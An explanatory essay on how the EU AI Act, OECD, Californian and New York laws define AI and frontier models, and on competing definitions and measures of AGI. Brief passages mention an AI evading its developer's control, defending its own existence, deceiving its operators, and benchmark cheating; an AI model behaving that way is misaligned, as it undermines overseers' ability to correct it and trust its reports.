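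They also consider the objection that a narrow system is good enough if it does its job. They reply that narrow systems are often brittle and hard to maintain when tasks change. That is a good reason to want generality in an office assistant, whose tasks change every day, but a much weaker reason to want it in a bar-code reader, which always does the same task.

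## How laws decide what counts as AI

On 1 November 2023, a Canadian House of Commons committee was studying how AI would affect workers when one of its members, Michelle Ferreri, asked whether self-checkouts in shops counted as AI. Marguerita Lane answered as a witness. She was an economist in the future of work unit of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that advises on policy. According to the transcript, the Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence, Number 086* (2023), Lane said that self-checkouts generally wouldn't count, because they typically scan a bar code, but that a machine in an Amazon warehouse that identified a product by sight generally would. She remarked that two technologies could "essentially do a very similar thing" and still fall on different sides of the definition.

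Lane had just defined AI as a computer system that enables machines to do tasks that would typically require human intelligence. This is close to Minsky's definition, and it doesn't obviously support her answer, because both machines identify the product in front of them. She could reply that the tasks are different, since people recognise tins by sight but have never read bar codes. Her answer would then depend on how narrowly we describe a task. More probably, she was judging the machines by their method. Engineers wrote the rule that the bar-code reader follows, whereas a machine that recognises products has usually learned from examples what they look like.

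Lane agreed that legislation has to define AI, but said that the European Union had struggled to do so and that even experts disagree. Ferreri then asked how the OECD chose which firms to survey about AI when AI had no settled definition. Lane replied that the OECD surveyed manufacturing and finance, where AI was more common, and included firms that did not use it. That explains the choice of firms, but a factory manager answering the survey would still have to decide whether the scanners on the packing line counted as AI.

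### The seven elements of the EU definition

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines the "AI systems" to which the Act applies. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements, most of which a bar-code reader meets.

| Element | Does the reader meet it? | Reason |
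|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | It is a device that runs a program. |
| Designed for "varying levels of autonomy" | Yes | No person specifies the number it reports. |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Makes no difference | The word "may" makes this optional. |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes | Its designers built it to report a number that passes the check. |
| "Infers" from its input how to generate outputs | Not on the Commission's reading | Engineers wrote all its rules. |
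| Outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Arguably | It works out an unknown number from reflected light. |
| Outputs can influence physical or virtual environments | Yes | The number determines what the till charges. |

The autonomy requirement is easy to satisfy. A system can meet it even if a person has to supply the input, as long as the system then produces an output that nobody has exactly specified. A bar-code reader meets it because the cashier only holds up the packet and the device works out the number, and a pocket calculator would meet it for the same reason.

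The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from the purpose its provider intends for it. The bar-code reader's objective is to report the right number, and its intended purpose is to help a shop charge the right price. Some philosophers deny that the reader has any goal of its own, but their objection has no legal force here, because a goal that the developer encodes is enough.

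Unlike Wang, who treats adaptation as essential, the Act makes learning after deployment optional. A bar-code reader that remembered which noise threshold had worked best would therefore be no closer to being an AI system under the Act. Requiring such learning would have been awkward, because the Act might then not have covered a language model whose weights stay fixed in use.

The Commission describes a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. The digits a bar-code reader outputs loosely fit that description, and rejecting a bad scan resembles a decision. Both points are arguable, but the case for excluding the reader from the Act rests mainly on the word "infers".

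### What "infers" means

In everyday English, a bar-code reader infers digits from a pattern of light, but the preamble to the EU's AI Act uses "infer" more strictly. *Recital 12*, on the European Commission's site, states that the definition of an AI system should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". It describes inference partly as a capability to derive models or algorithms from inputs or data.

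The Commission concludes that "infers how to generate outputs" refers to the phase in which developers build the system. Whether a bar-code reader counts as AI therefore depends more on how it got its rules than on what it does at the till. The preamble accepts two kinds of technique. In machine learning, a system learns from data how to achieve an objective. In "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", a system draws conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

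A camera system that learned to recognise products from labelled photographs clearly uses the first kind. For a bar-code reader, engineers supplied the digit patterns, the check-digit rule and the procedure for trying another threshold. The Commission's reading therefore leads to Lane's two verdicts and provides a reason for them.

It also has an odd consequence. Suppose one manufacturer types the ten digit patterns into a reader, while another trains a small neural network on a million labelled scans until it finds the same patterns. Both readers give the same number for every label, but only the second would seem to be an AI system. Block's objection to stored answers would not distinguish them, because both do the same thing when they scan a label.

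The second kind of technique makes the boundary harder to find. The Commission counts early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although people wrote their rules too. These programs used knowledge supplied by doctors to draw conclusions from a patient's symptoms. The Commission lists searching and matching among the operations of such systems, and a bar-code reader matches widths against a table and may search through several thresholds. An improved reader that works out a smudged digit from the check digit also draws a conclusion from encoded knowledge. It solves one equation, whereas a medical program might chain together hundreds of rules, but the Act does not specify how much reasoning a system must do to count as AI.

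### Which simple systems the Commission excludes

The European Commission approved a draft of the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines describe four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition even if some of them infer "in a narrow manner".

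A bar-code reader belongs to the group called basic data processing. Systems in this group follow fixed instructions written by people, without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. The Commission's examples include an ordinary spreadsheet and a database that finds every customer who bought a certain product last month.

The Commission also excludes classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer when an exact one would take too long. Its example is a chess program that uses minimax, a method of looking ahead that assumes each player will choose the best move, and judges positions by a formula it did not learn from data. Deep Blue, one of the best-known achievements in the history of AI, worked largely this way, so it might not be an AI system under the guidelines.

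The Commission also excludes simple prediction systems, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's temperatures. Such a program does learn from data, in a trivial sense, and the Commission accepts that these systems may technically rely on machine learning. It excludes them because a basic statistical rule can match their performance.

The remaining group covers systems that improve or speed up established methods of optimisation. A weather service might train a model to approximate the physics of clouds so that its simulation runs faster, and a satellite operator might use one to allocate bandwidth. The Commission excludes these systems because it considers that they do not go beyond basic data processing. It suggests that many years of use may be a sign of this.

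The guidelines exclude the database and the chess program because of their methods, the temperature forecast because of its results, and the optimisation tools partly because of their age. Age is a poor test, and using it comes close to accepting the old joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. A test that excluded bar-code scanners because shops have used them since 1974 might also exclude the neural networks that banks have used to read handwritten cheques since the 1990s, even though those networks learned from data. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, but a few pages later they exclude minimax, which is a search method, and several kinds of optimisation.

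Critics noticed such problems immediately. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties titled its 7 February 2025 response *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*. Lawyers at Data Protection Report warned in *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) that one exclusion could remove from the Act many systems that would otherwise have had to meet its requirements for high-risk AI. The wording could matter a lot for credit scoring, for example. Banks have long used logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method, to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and the Act treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The guidelines list logistic regression among the traditional methods they exclude, but they do so while discussing optimisation, so it isn't clear whether a bank could rely on the exclusion for credit scoring.

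If a court decided that a bar-code reader was an AI system under the EU's AI Act, the shop using it would probably have little or nothing to do. The Act regulates mainly by risk, and the Commission points out that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under it. The EU amended the Act substantially in July 2026 but did not change its definition of an AI system, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows by marking every change in the text.

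### The OECD and a federal survey

The EU's wording closely follows a definition that the OECD's member countries revised in November 2023. But the OECD explains "infer" differently. Its *AI system definition update* says that a system infers how to generate outputs when it takes in information from its surroundings and uses at least one model, together with its algorithms, to work out a result. The update gives the example of a neural network that recognises objects in images, and adds that people or machines may supply the rules and data.

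This describes what a system does in use rather than how its developers built it, and a bar-code reader comes much closer to satisfying it. The reader takes in light and processes it with an algorithm. Whether it uses a "model" is debatable, though a table that links patterns of bars to digits might be a very small one. So Lane's answer about self-checkouts is easier to derive from the Commission's guidelines than from the OECD's explanation. The OECD can be somewhat looser because it was not writing a law. Its March 2024 explanatory memorandum (OECD 2024) describes the definition as being for the purposes of its recommendation on AI, which is not legally binding.

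*Technology Definitions*, a form for an American federal survey, defines intelligence itself, which the EU and the OECD avoid doing. According to the form, a thing is intelligent if it can "perceive, analyze, determine response and act appropriately" in its surroundings. The definition is thin, and a bar-code reader fits it well. Its photodetector perceives the label, its decoder analyses the signal, the check digit determines whether it reports a number, and it acts appropriately by reporting the right one.

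The form then gives examples, which would lead most respondents to a different answer. They include speech recognition, machine learning and machine vision, which the form defines as the use of sensors and software to let images serve as input for computer applications. A laser scanner doesn't form an image, but many newer bar-code readers photograph the label and decode the photograph. Taken literally, the definition covers these readers, so a shop that replaced its laser scanners with camera-based ones would count as having started to use AI. If many shops answered this way, the survey would show a surge in AI use among retailers when they had only changed their scanners.

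### Laws about the most capable models

The most powerful AI models are clearly AI, but legislators who want to regulate them specifically have to distinguish them from other AI models. Ranking models by intelligence would require a scale that nobody has. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have instead relied mostly on the amount of computation used in training, the developer's revenue, and descriptions of what a model can do.

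The laws measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion pieces of text therefore needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Law | Category | Training compute | Other conditions |
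|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model | 10²³ as a guide | Significant generality and a wide range of tasks |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ | High-impact capabilities, or a Commission decision |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier model | Above 10²⁶ | Broad training data, general output, adaptability |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developer | Has trained or begun training a frontier model | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
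| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier model and large frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ | Much the same as California's |

The EU figure of 10²³ comes from guidelines published in July 2025. A model below that figure can still qualify, and one above it can fail to qualify, depending on whether it shows "significant generality", which the Commission has not defined (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A weather model, for example, is likely to be too specialised.

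Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below this higher threshold. The Commission explains in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the aim is to capture the most advanced models at any given time or those with an equivalent impact. "Most advanced" implies that models can be ranked in some way, and training compute provides a provisional ranking.

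California's governor approved SB 53 in September 2025. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) begins with a definition of an AI model much like the OECD's, and it doesn't exclude rules that people write. Legislators can leave the first definition vague when later ones are strict, and this law's duties apply only to developers of models that meet several further conditions. A bar-code reader might fit the first definition, but its developer would have no duties under the law because the reader has no broad training data and isn't general.

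The California law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law lists these abilities because of the harm they could cause, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether the model is intelligent. Developers use similar lists in their own safety policies.

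New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original act defined large developers by their spending on computing, which had to exceed $5 million on one model and $100 million in total. The amended act uses revenue instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

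### Is compute a good substitute?

Training compute has properties that a legal scale needs and intelligence lacks. It has a true zero, so 10²⁶ operations are ten times as many as 10²⁵, and any two models can be ranked by it. A bar-code reader whose rules engineers wrote by hand scores zero because it involved no training. Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will need before they train it, so they can tell whether the law will apply.

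Californian officials must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires them to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell early if they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on compute does well on the first two. Outsiders can estimate compute from a model's size and training data, but developers now often keep both secret.

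SB 53 counts the operations used in later training as well as those in the original run. If the developer of the 4.5 × 10²⁵ model uses another 6 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding successful attempts, the total becomes 1.05 × 10²⁶ and exceeds the law's threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that detailed standards will also have to deal with models that several groups develop together.

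The main weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure the resources used to train a model rather than its abilities. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, argues that the thresholds have no strong technical basis. As training becomes more efficient, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. A small model distilled with 10²⁴ operations from one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ may keep much of the large model's ability, although its own training falls far below every threshold for the most powerful models. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the amendments removed that provision.

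Running a model also takes compute, and reasoning models use a great deal of it on each answer, but a training threshold does not count it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues more broadly that the abilities of an AI system come increasingly from the software around its models and the computing power used to run them. If one company used a model to answer customers' questions and another ran a thousand copies of the same model to write and test programs all night, the training figure would be the same for both.

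Maldonado also objects that the thresholds will soon cover too many models. The Biden administration chose 10²⁶ in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 passed it in February 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

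Whether that is a fault depends on what the law is for. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced models, a fixed threshold will soon be far too low. But if 200 models could each help someone make a biological weapon, a law against that danger ought to cover all 200. The greater worry for such a law is that more efficient training will let dangerous models stay below the threshold.

Revenue is easier to check than compute, since companies keep accounts, but it is even less related to a model's ability. A revenue threshold mainly identifies developers who can afford the paperwork. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train a frontier model and still avoid the stricter duties. The Californian legislators wrote in the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

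Maldonado would replace the fixed thresholds with a definition based on dangerous capabilities and have a federal body keep it up to date. Dangerous capabilities are the right target, but nobody can test a model before it exists, so a developer would learn whether the law applied only after building the model. Somebody would also have to choose the tests, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a result can depend on how testers treat cheating.

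The EU's arrangement is a reasonable compromise because it uses compute to choose which models get attention first, but lets evidence about their abilities change the outcome. Under Recital 111 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, benchmarks should supplement the threshold. A developer can also rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This comparison is easy if the model is worse at everything. But a model that is worse at law and programming and better at designing viruses might have a lower average score than the leaders, and the Commission would be foolish to accept that average as evidence that the model is less capable.

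## What counts as an advanced AI

Lawmakers can avoid deciding how intelligent a model is by counting the computation used to train it. Developers and forecasters can't avoid the question so easily, because they treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal that a company will reach or an event that will happen in some year. The term roughly means AI that matches the breadth and level of human ability, but definitions vary widely. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample. One, from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, covers any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and about as resourceful and reliable as a human. Another requires an AI to be better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

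### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A bar-code reader does a little of this work, since shops used to pay cashiers to type in prices, but nowhere near most of it.

Which work counts as "most" work depends on the date. In 1800 most people in most countries worked on the land. Self-driving farm machinery could outperform them at much of that work, but nobody would call it AGI. OpenAI presumably means the work people do now, but machines keep changing which work that is. The plural "systems" also leaves open whether one system must do most of the work or thousands of narrow ones could share it.

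*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) objects that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. It adds that the law or public opinion might stop a system from doing valuable work it is capable of. Profit is an even worse measure. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman repeated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term.

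### Most cognitive tasks, and levels of performance

In April 2025 Google DeepMind described AGI as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. This drops the reference to money, but it doesn't specify which tasks or which humans. Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, had raised both questions about an earlier definition of this kind.

Their scheme replaces the single threshold with two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

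| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | People doing online piecework through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
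| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

Calculators do arithmetic better than any person, so on performance alone they belong at level 5 with AlphaFold, but Morris and colleagues put them at level 0. This is hard to reconcile with their principle that a definition should focus on what a system can do, not how it does it. The bar-code reader raises the same problem, since it is superhuman at its one task but otherwise resembles a calculator. If level 0 is for things nobody thinks of as AI, then people must already think of a device as AI before its performance can affect its level.

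The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. A program that translates Welsh badly may still translate it better than 99% of all adults, because most adults know no Welsh, but worse than nearly every translator.

A general system has to reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues hesitate to give a percentage, but they think it will be very high and below 100%, since people don't do everything well either. They say many older definitions of AGI correspond to level 2, while OpenAI's fits level 4 better. So two people could agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one requires the 50th percentile and the other the 99th.

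Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, offer graded levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised Morris and colleagues for allowing only two categories, "narrow" and "general". The criticism is fair, because a system that could do all the work of a law firm and nothing else would be classed as narrow, like a bar-code reader.

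### Ten abilities from human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and in its skill at each. To make this precise, they use the theory behind most modern IQ tests, which combines Carroll's hierarchy of abilities with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. They take ten broad abilities from this theory, divide each into narrower ones, and give each broad ability a tenth of the total score. An AI that gets full marks on all ten counts as AGI.

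| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These scores are now out of date, but the zeros for memory storage still illustrate the method. Developers had partly made up for the lack of lasting memory by letting models take in very long texts at once or search for documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and test for the missing ability itself. Someone who only wants the work done may not care which ability the model uses, just as an employer may not mind whether a clerk remembers a customer's address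 or looks it up.

A calculator might score one point on this scale, for fast arithmetic, if an examiner typed in the sums. A bar-code reader would score zero, because none of the tests measures bar-code reading. Neither score depends on how the device works inside, so this definition avoids the awkward boundary at level 0.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that taking the abilities from an existing theory prevents a developer from passing by choosing the ones at which its model excels. But it says that people who adapt the theory to machines still make choices, such as how to weight the abilities, and should disclose them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version of the theory with sixteen broad human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of these, including smell, touch and bodily movement, because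 they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs.

Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed their own list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It names ten faculties, including attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking. They would test each faculty with unpublished tasks and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. The perceptual abilities on their list include detecting contrast between light and dark areas, which is the first thing a bar-code reader does with a label. A bar-code reader would therefore get some credit, though surely not enough to approach the median person in perception as a whole.

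They report a profile of ten results instead of a total, and say that a system scoring above the median on all ten faculties would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the system would not match half the people on all ten at once. If the faculties all correlate at 0.5 and scores follow the bell curve, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. If the faculties are unrelated, it is one in 1,024. A "human-level" standard can therefore be one that most people fail. A machine slightly above the median on everything would have a more even profile than most people, but at a correlation of 0.5 it would outscore only about one person in eleven on all ten faculties.

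### A different way to average

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead. A system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend looking at the whole profile. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps a single number but changes the averaging, so that strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

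M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

where p determines how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, also called the arithmetic mean. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the nth root.

Suppose a system has four abilities and scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on them. Its arithmetic mean is 2.8 / 4 = 0.70. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.52. Its harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1), or 0.30.

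The choice of rule can reverse a ranking, as it did for the person with three marks of 6 and the machine with 9, 9 and 2. It also affects what a developer would work on. Raising the weak ability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.025 to the arithmetic mean, and so does raising one of the strong abilities from 0.9 to 1. With the geometric mean, the first change adds about 0.10 and the second about 0.01.

Fourati doesn't choose one value of p. His coherence measure is the average of M(p) over all values from −1 to 1, which comes to about 0.51 for the uneven system. Applied to the scores from Hendrycks and colleagues, it reduces GPT-4 from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (He uses a total for GPT-5 that is one point higher than the one in the table.)

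The idea is sensible, because a surgeon with excellent hands and no memory of the patient is not a moderately good surgeon. But the 24% figure is sensitive to how Fourati treats zeros. A single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth instead, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36%.

How abilities are divided matters even more. The theory of human abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it in two. If we recombine the two and average their scores, GPT-5 no longer has a zero, and its coherence score rises above 50%, while the arithmetic mean rises only to about 61%. A measure that severely penalizes weak abilities therefore also depends heavily on what counts as a separate ability.

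As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak evidence, because percentages on unrelated tests have no common unit, and he could have found a test on which GPT-5 scored 58%.

Fourati also applied the measure to 17 benchmarks, where Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, came first with 67%. Its ordinary average was 72%, so the stricter rule made little difference. Gemini had no score near zero, but none of the benchmarks tested lasting memory. Fourati says such a percentage cannot represent progress towards AGI if the tests omit an essential ability.

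### GPT-6 Astra and its two scores

A dispute in September 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed that people can agree on the tasks in a test and still disagree about the score. Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan its actions. Earlier models could hardly do this. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

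A harness is the software that shows the model each situation in the game and passes on its actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward any notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The Provider Adapter run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

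The higher figure was reported more widely. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted making the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase over Sol.

OpenAI had objected to the usual harness before Astra came out. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

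Neither harness gives the model the answers, so the choice between them depends on what we want to know. The Standard harness suits comparisons because it tests every model under the same conditions. Those conditions can still be unfair to some models, because a model trained to use its earlier reasoning loses more than one that never had it. A person who had to forget their reasoning after every move and rely on notes would also do worse. A customer buying the complete product would learn more from the adapter.

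Burnell and colleagues had discussed this problem six months earlier. They recommend testing whole systems, including built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal the parts and the parts may not be separable. They accept the uncomfortable consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Their remedy is to give the people being compared with the machine the same tools. That works well for calculators and internet searches, but it's hard to see an equivalent here, since people keep their reasoning between moves anyway.

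Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt called the model "a meaningful step change" in handling new environments and learning to do so efficiently. Astra also needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. These claims are compatible because success on one demanding test is strong evidence about only one kind of learning. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which is worth 10 points out of 100. By their method, a model with GPT-5's profile could gain at most 3 points from perfect results on such puzzles.

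### Forecasts for different definitions

Forecasters give dates decades apart for the arrival of AGI, partly because they are answering different questions. On 26 July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus showed 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". To count as weakly general, a single system has to pass a version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The second question requires a longer Turing test with images and sound, high marks in many academic subjects, programming skill, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

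These requirements probably explain most of the four-year difference, though different people may have answered the two questions (about 1,800 for one and 1,900 for the other). The dates also depend on when somebody runs the tests and announces the result. A system might have all the abilities needed for the easier question a year before anyone arranges the right kind of Turing test.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. The median was 2050 among the experts on its panel and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. To count as AGI under the institute's definition, a system has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This standard is demanding because a system that surpassed the best lawyers, programmers and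 accountants but was a mediocre speech therapist would fail it.

But the definition can't explain the whole gap between 2032 and 2050. The institute's definition is easier to meet than Metaculus's in one respect, since it doesn't require a robot. Experts and superforecasters also considered the same definition, so the three-year difference between them must come from something else. The two organisations asked different people, and the institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who agrees, and whose median date is 2050 if AGI does arrive before 2100, thinks there is a 40% probability of AGI by 2050. Without that assumption, their median date would be later than 2050, which widens the gap with Metaculus.

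The effect of the definition would be much clearer if the same forecasters gave dates for all three questions. A newspaper that reports "AGI in 2032" or "AGI in 2050" leaves out most of what a reader needs to prepare for either.

### Thresholds for particular dangers

Someone deciding whether to release a model may not need to know whether it is AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. One could design pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, another could attack power grids and financial systems, and a third could acquire resources and defend its own existence. Each would matter greatly even if it couldn't understand a film or remember yesterday's conversation.

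Developers already set thresholds by domain. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at that level and decided to give only a small group of testers access to its full cybersecurity abilities. That decision did not depend on whether Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

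This approach also classifies narrow systems correctly. A program that could only design viruses would be narrow AI under every definition of AGI, and it would score close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. A threshold based on general capability would miss it, and so would a law based only on training compute. A bar-code reader is not dangerous, so a regulator doesn't need to decide whether it is intelligent.

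Morris and colleagues connect risk with overall levels. They expect Expert AGI to displace many workers. They expect most concerns about extreme risks to emerge at the Virtuoso and superhuman levels, where a system might deceive the people operating it. But they note that the order in which a system acquires its skills may also matter, since one that learned chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous. Two systems at the same overall level could therefore need different precautions.

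### What overall ability can predict

The best argument for keeping an overall measure is that testers can't test everything. A list of thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, and a new model may have abilities that aren't on any list. If abilities usually rise together, a model's general level gives some warning of what it can do in areas nobody has tested.

Krakauer's average correlation of 0.71 between core benchmarks, after allowing for release dates, gives an idea of how much warning a test of one ability provides about another. Suppose that an untested ability, such as persuasion, has the same correlation with a tested one, and that scores follow the bell curve. If a model is two standard deviations above average on the tested ability, our best guess for persuasion is 0.71 × 2, or 1.42, standard deviations above average. The model has about a 98% chance of being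 above average at persuasion. But if persuasion becomes dangerous at 2.5 standard deviations above average, the model has only about a 6% chance of having reached that point.

A high general level is a good reason to test a model for more abilities. The 6% is high enough to justify an expensive investigation, but not to justify treating the model as dangerous without one. A low general level provides limited reassurance, because developers can train a model to be unusually strong in one field. The correlation of 0.71 also comes from benchmarks such as mathematics and programming, so it may not hold for deception or work with viruses.

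General ability may also be dangerous more directly. An attack on a hospital's computers might require programming, planning over several weeks and a convincing phone call to an employee. A model that was excellent at only one of these would need human help, while one that was fairly good at all of them might not. Fourati's averaging is useful in cases like this, because a plan can fail at its weakest step. The average should then include only the abilities the plan needs, and can leave out musical judgement, which Hendrycks and colleagues count.

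The ability to learn deserves special attention for a similar reason. Morris and colleagues suggest that a system's progress to higher levels may speed up once it can acquire new skills. Testers who found no dangerous knowledge in such a system would still have to ask what it could learn later. A threshold for learning would fit into the existing lists alongside cybersecurity, and it would serve much of the purpose people expect of the idea of AGI.

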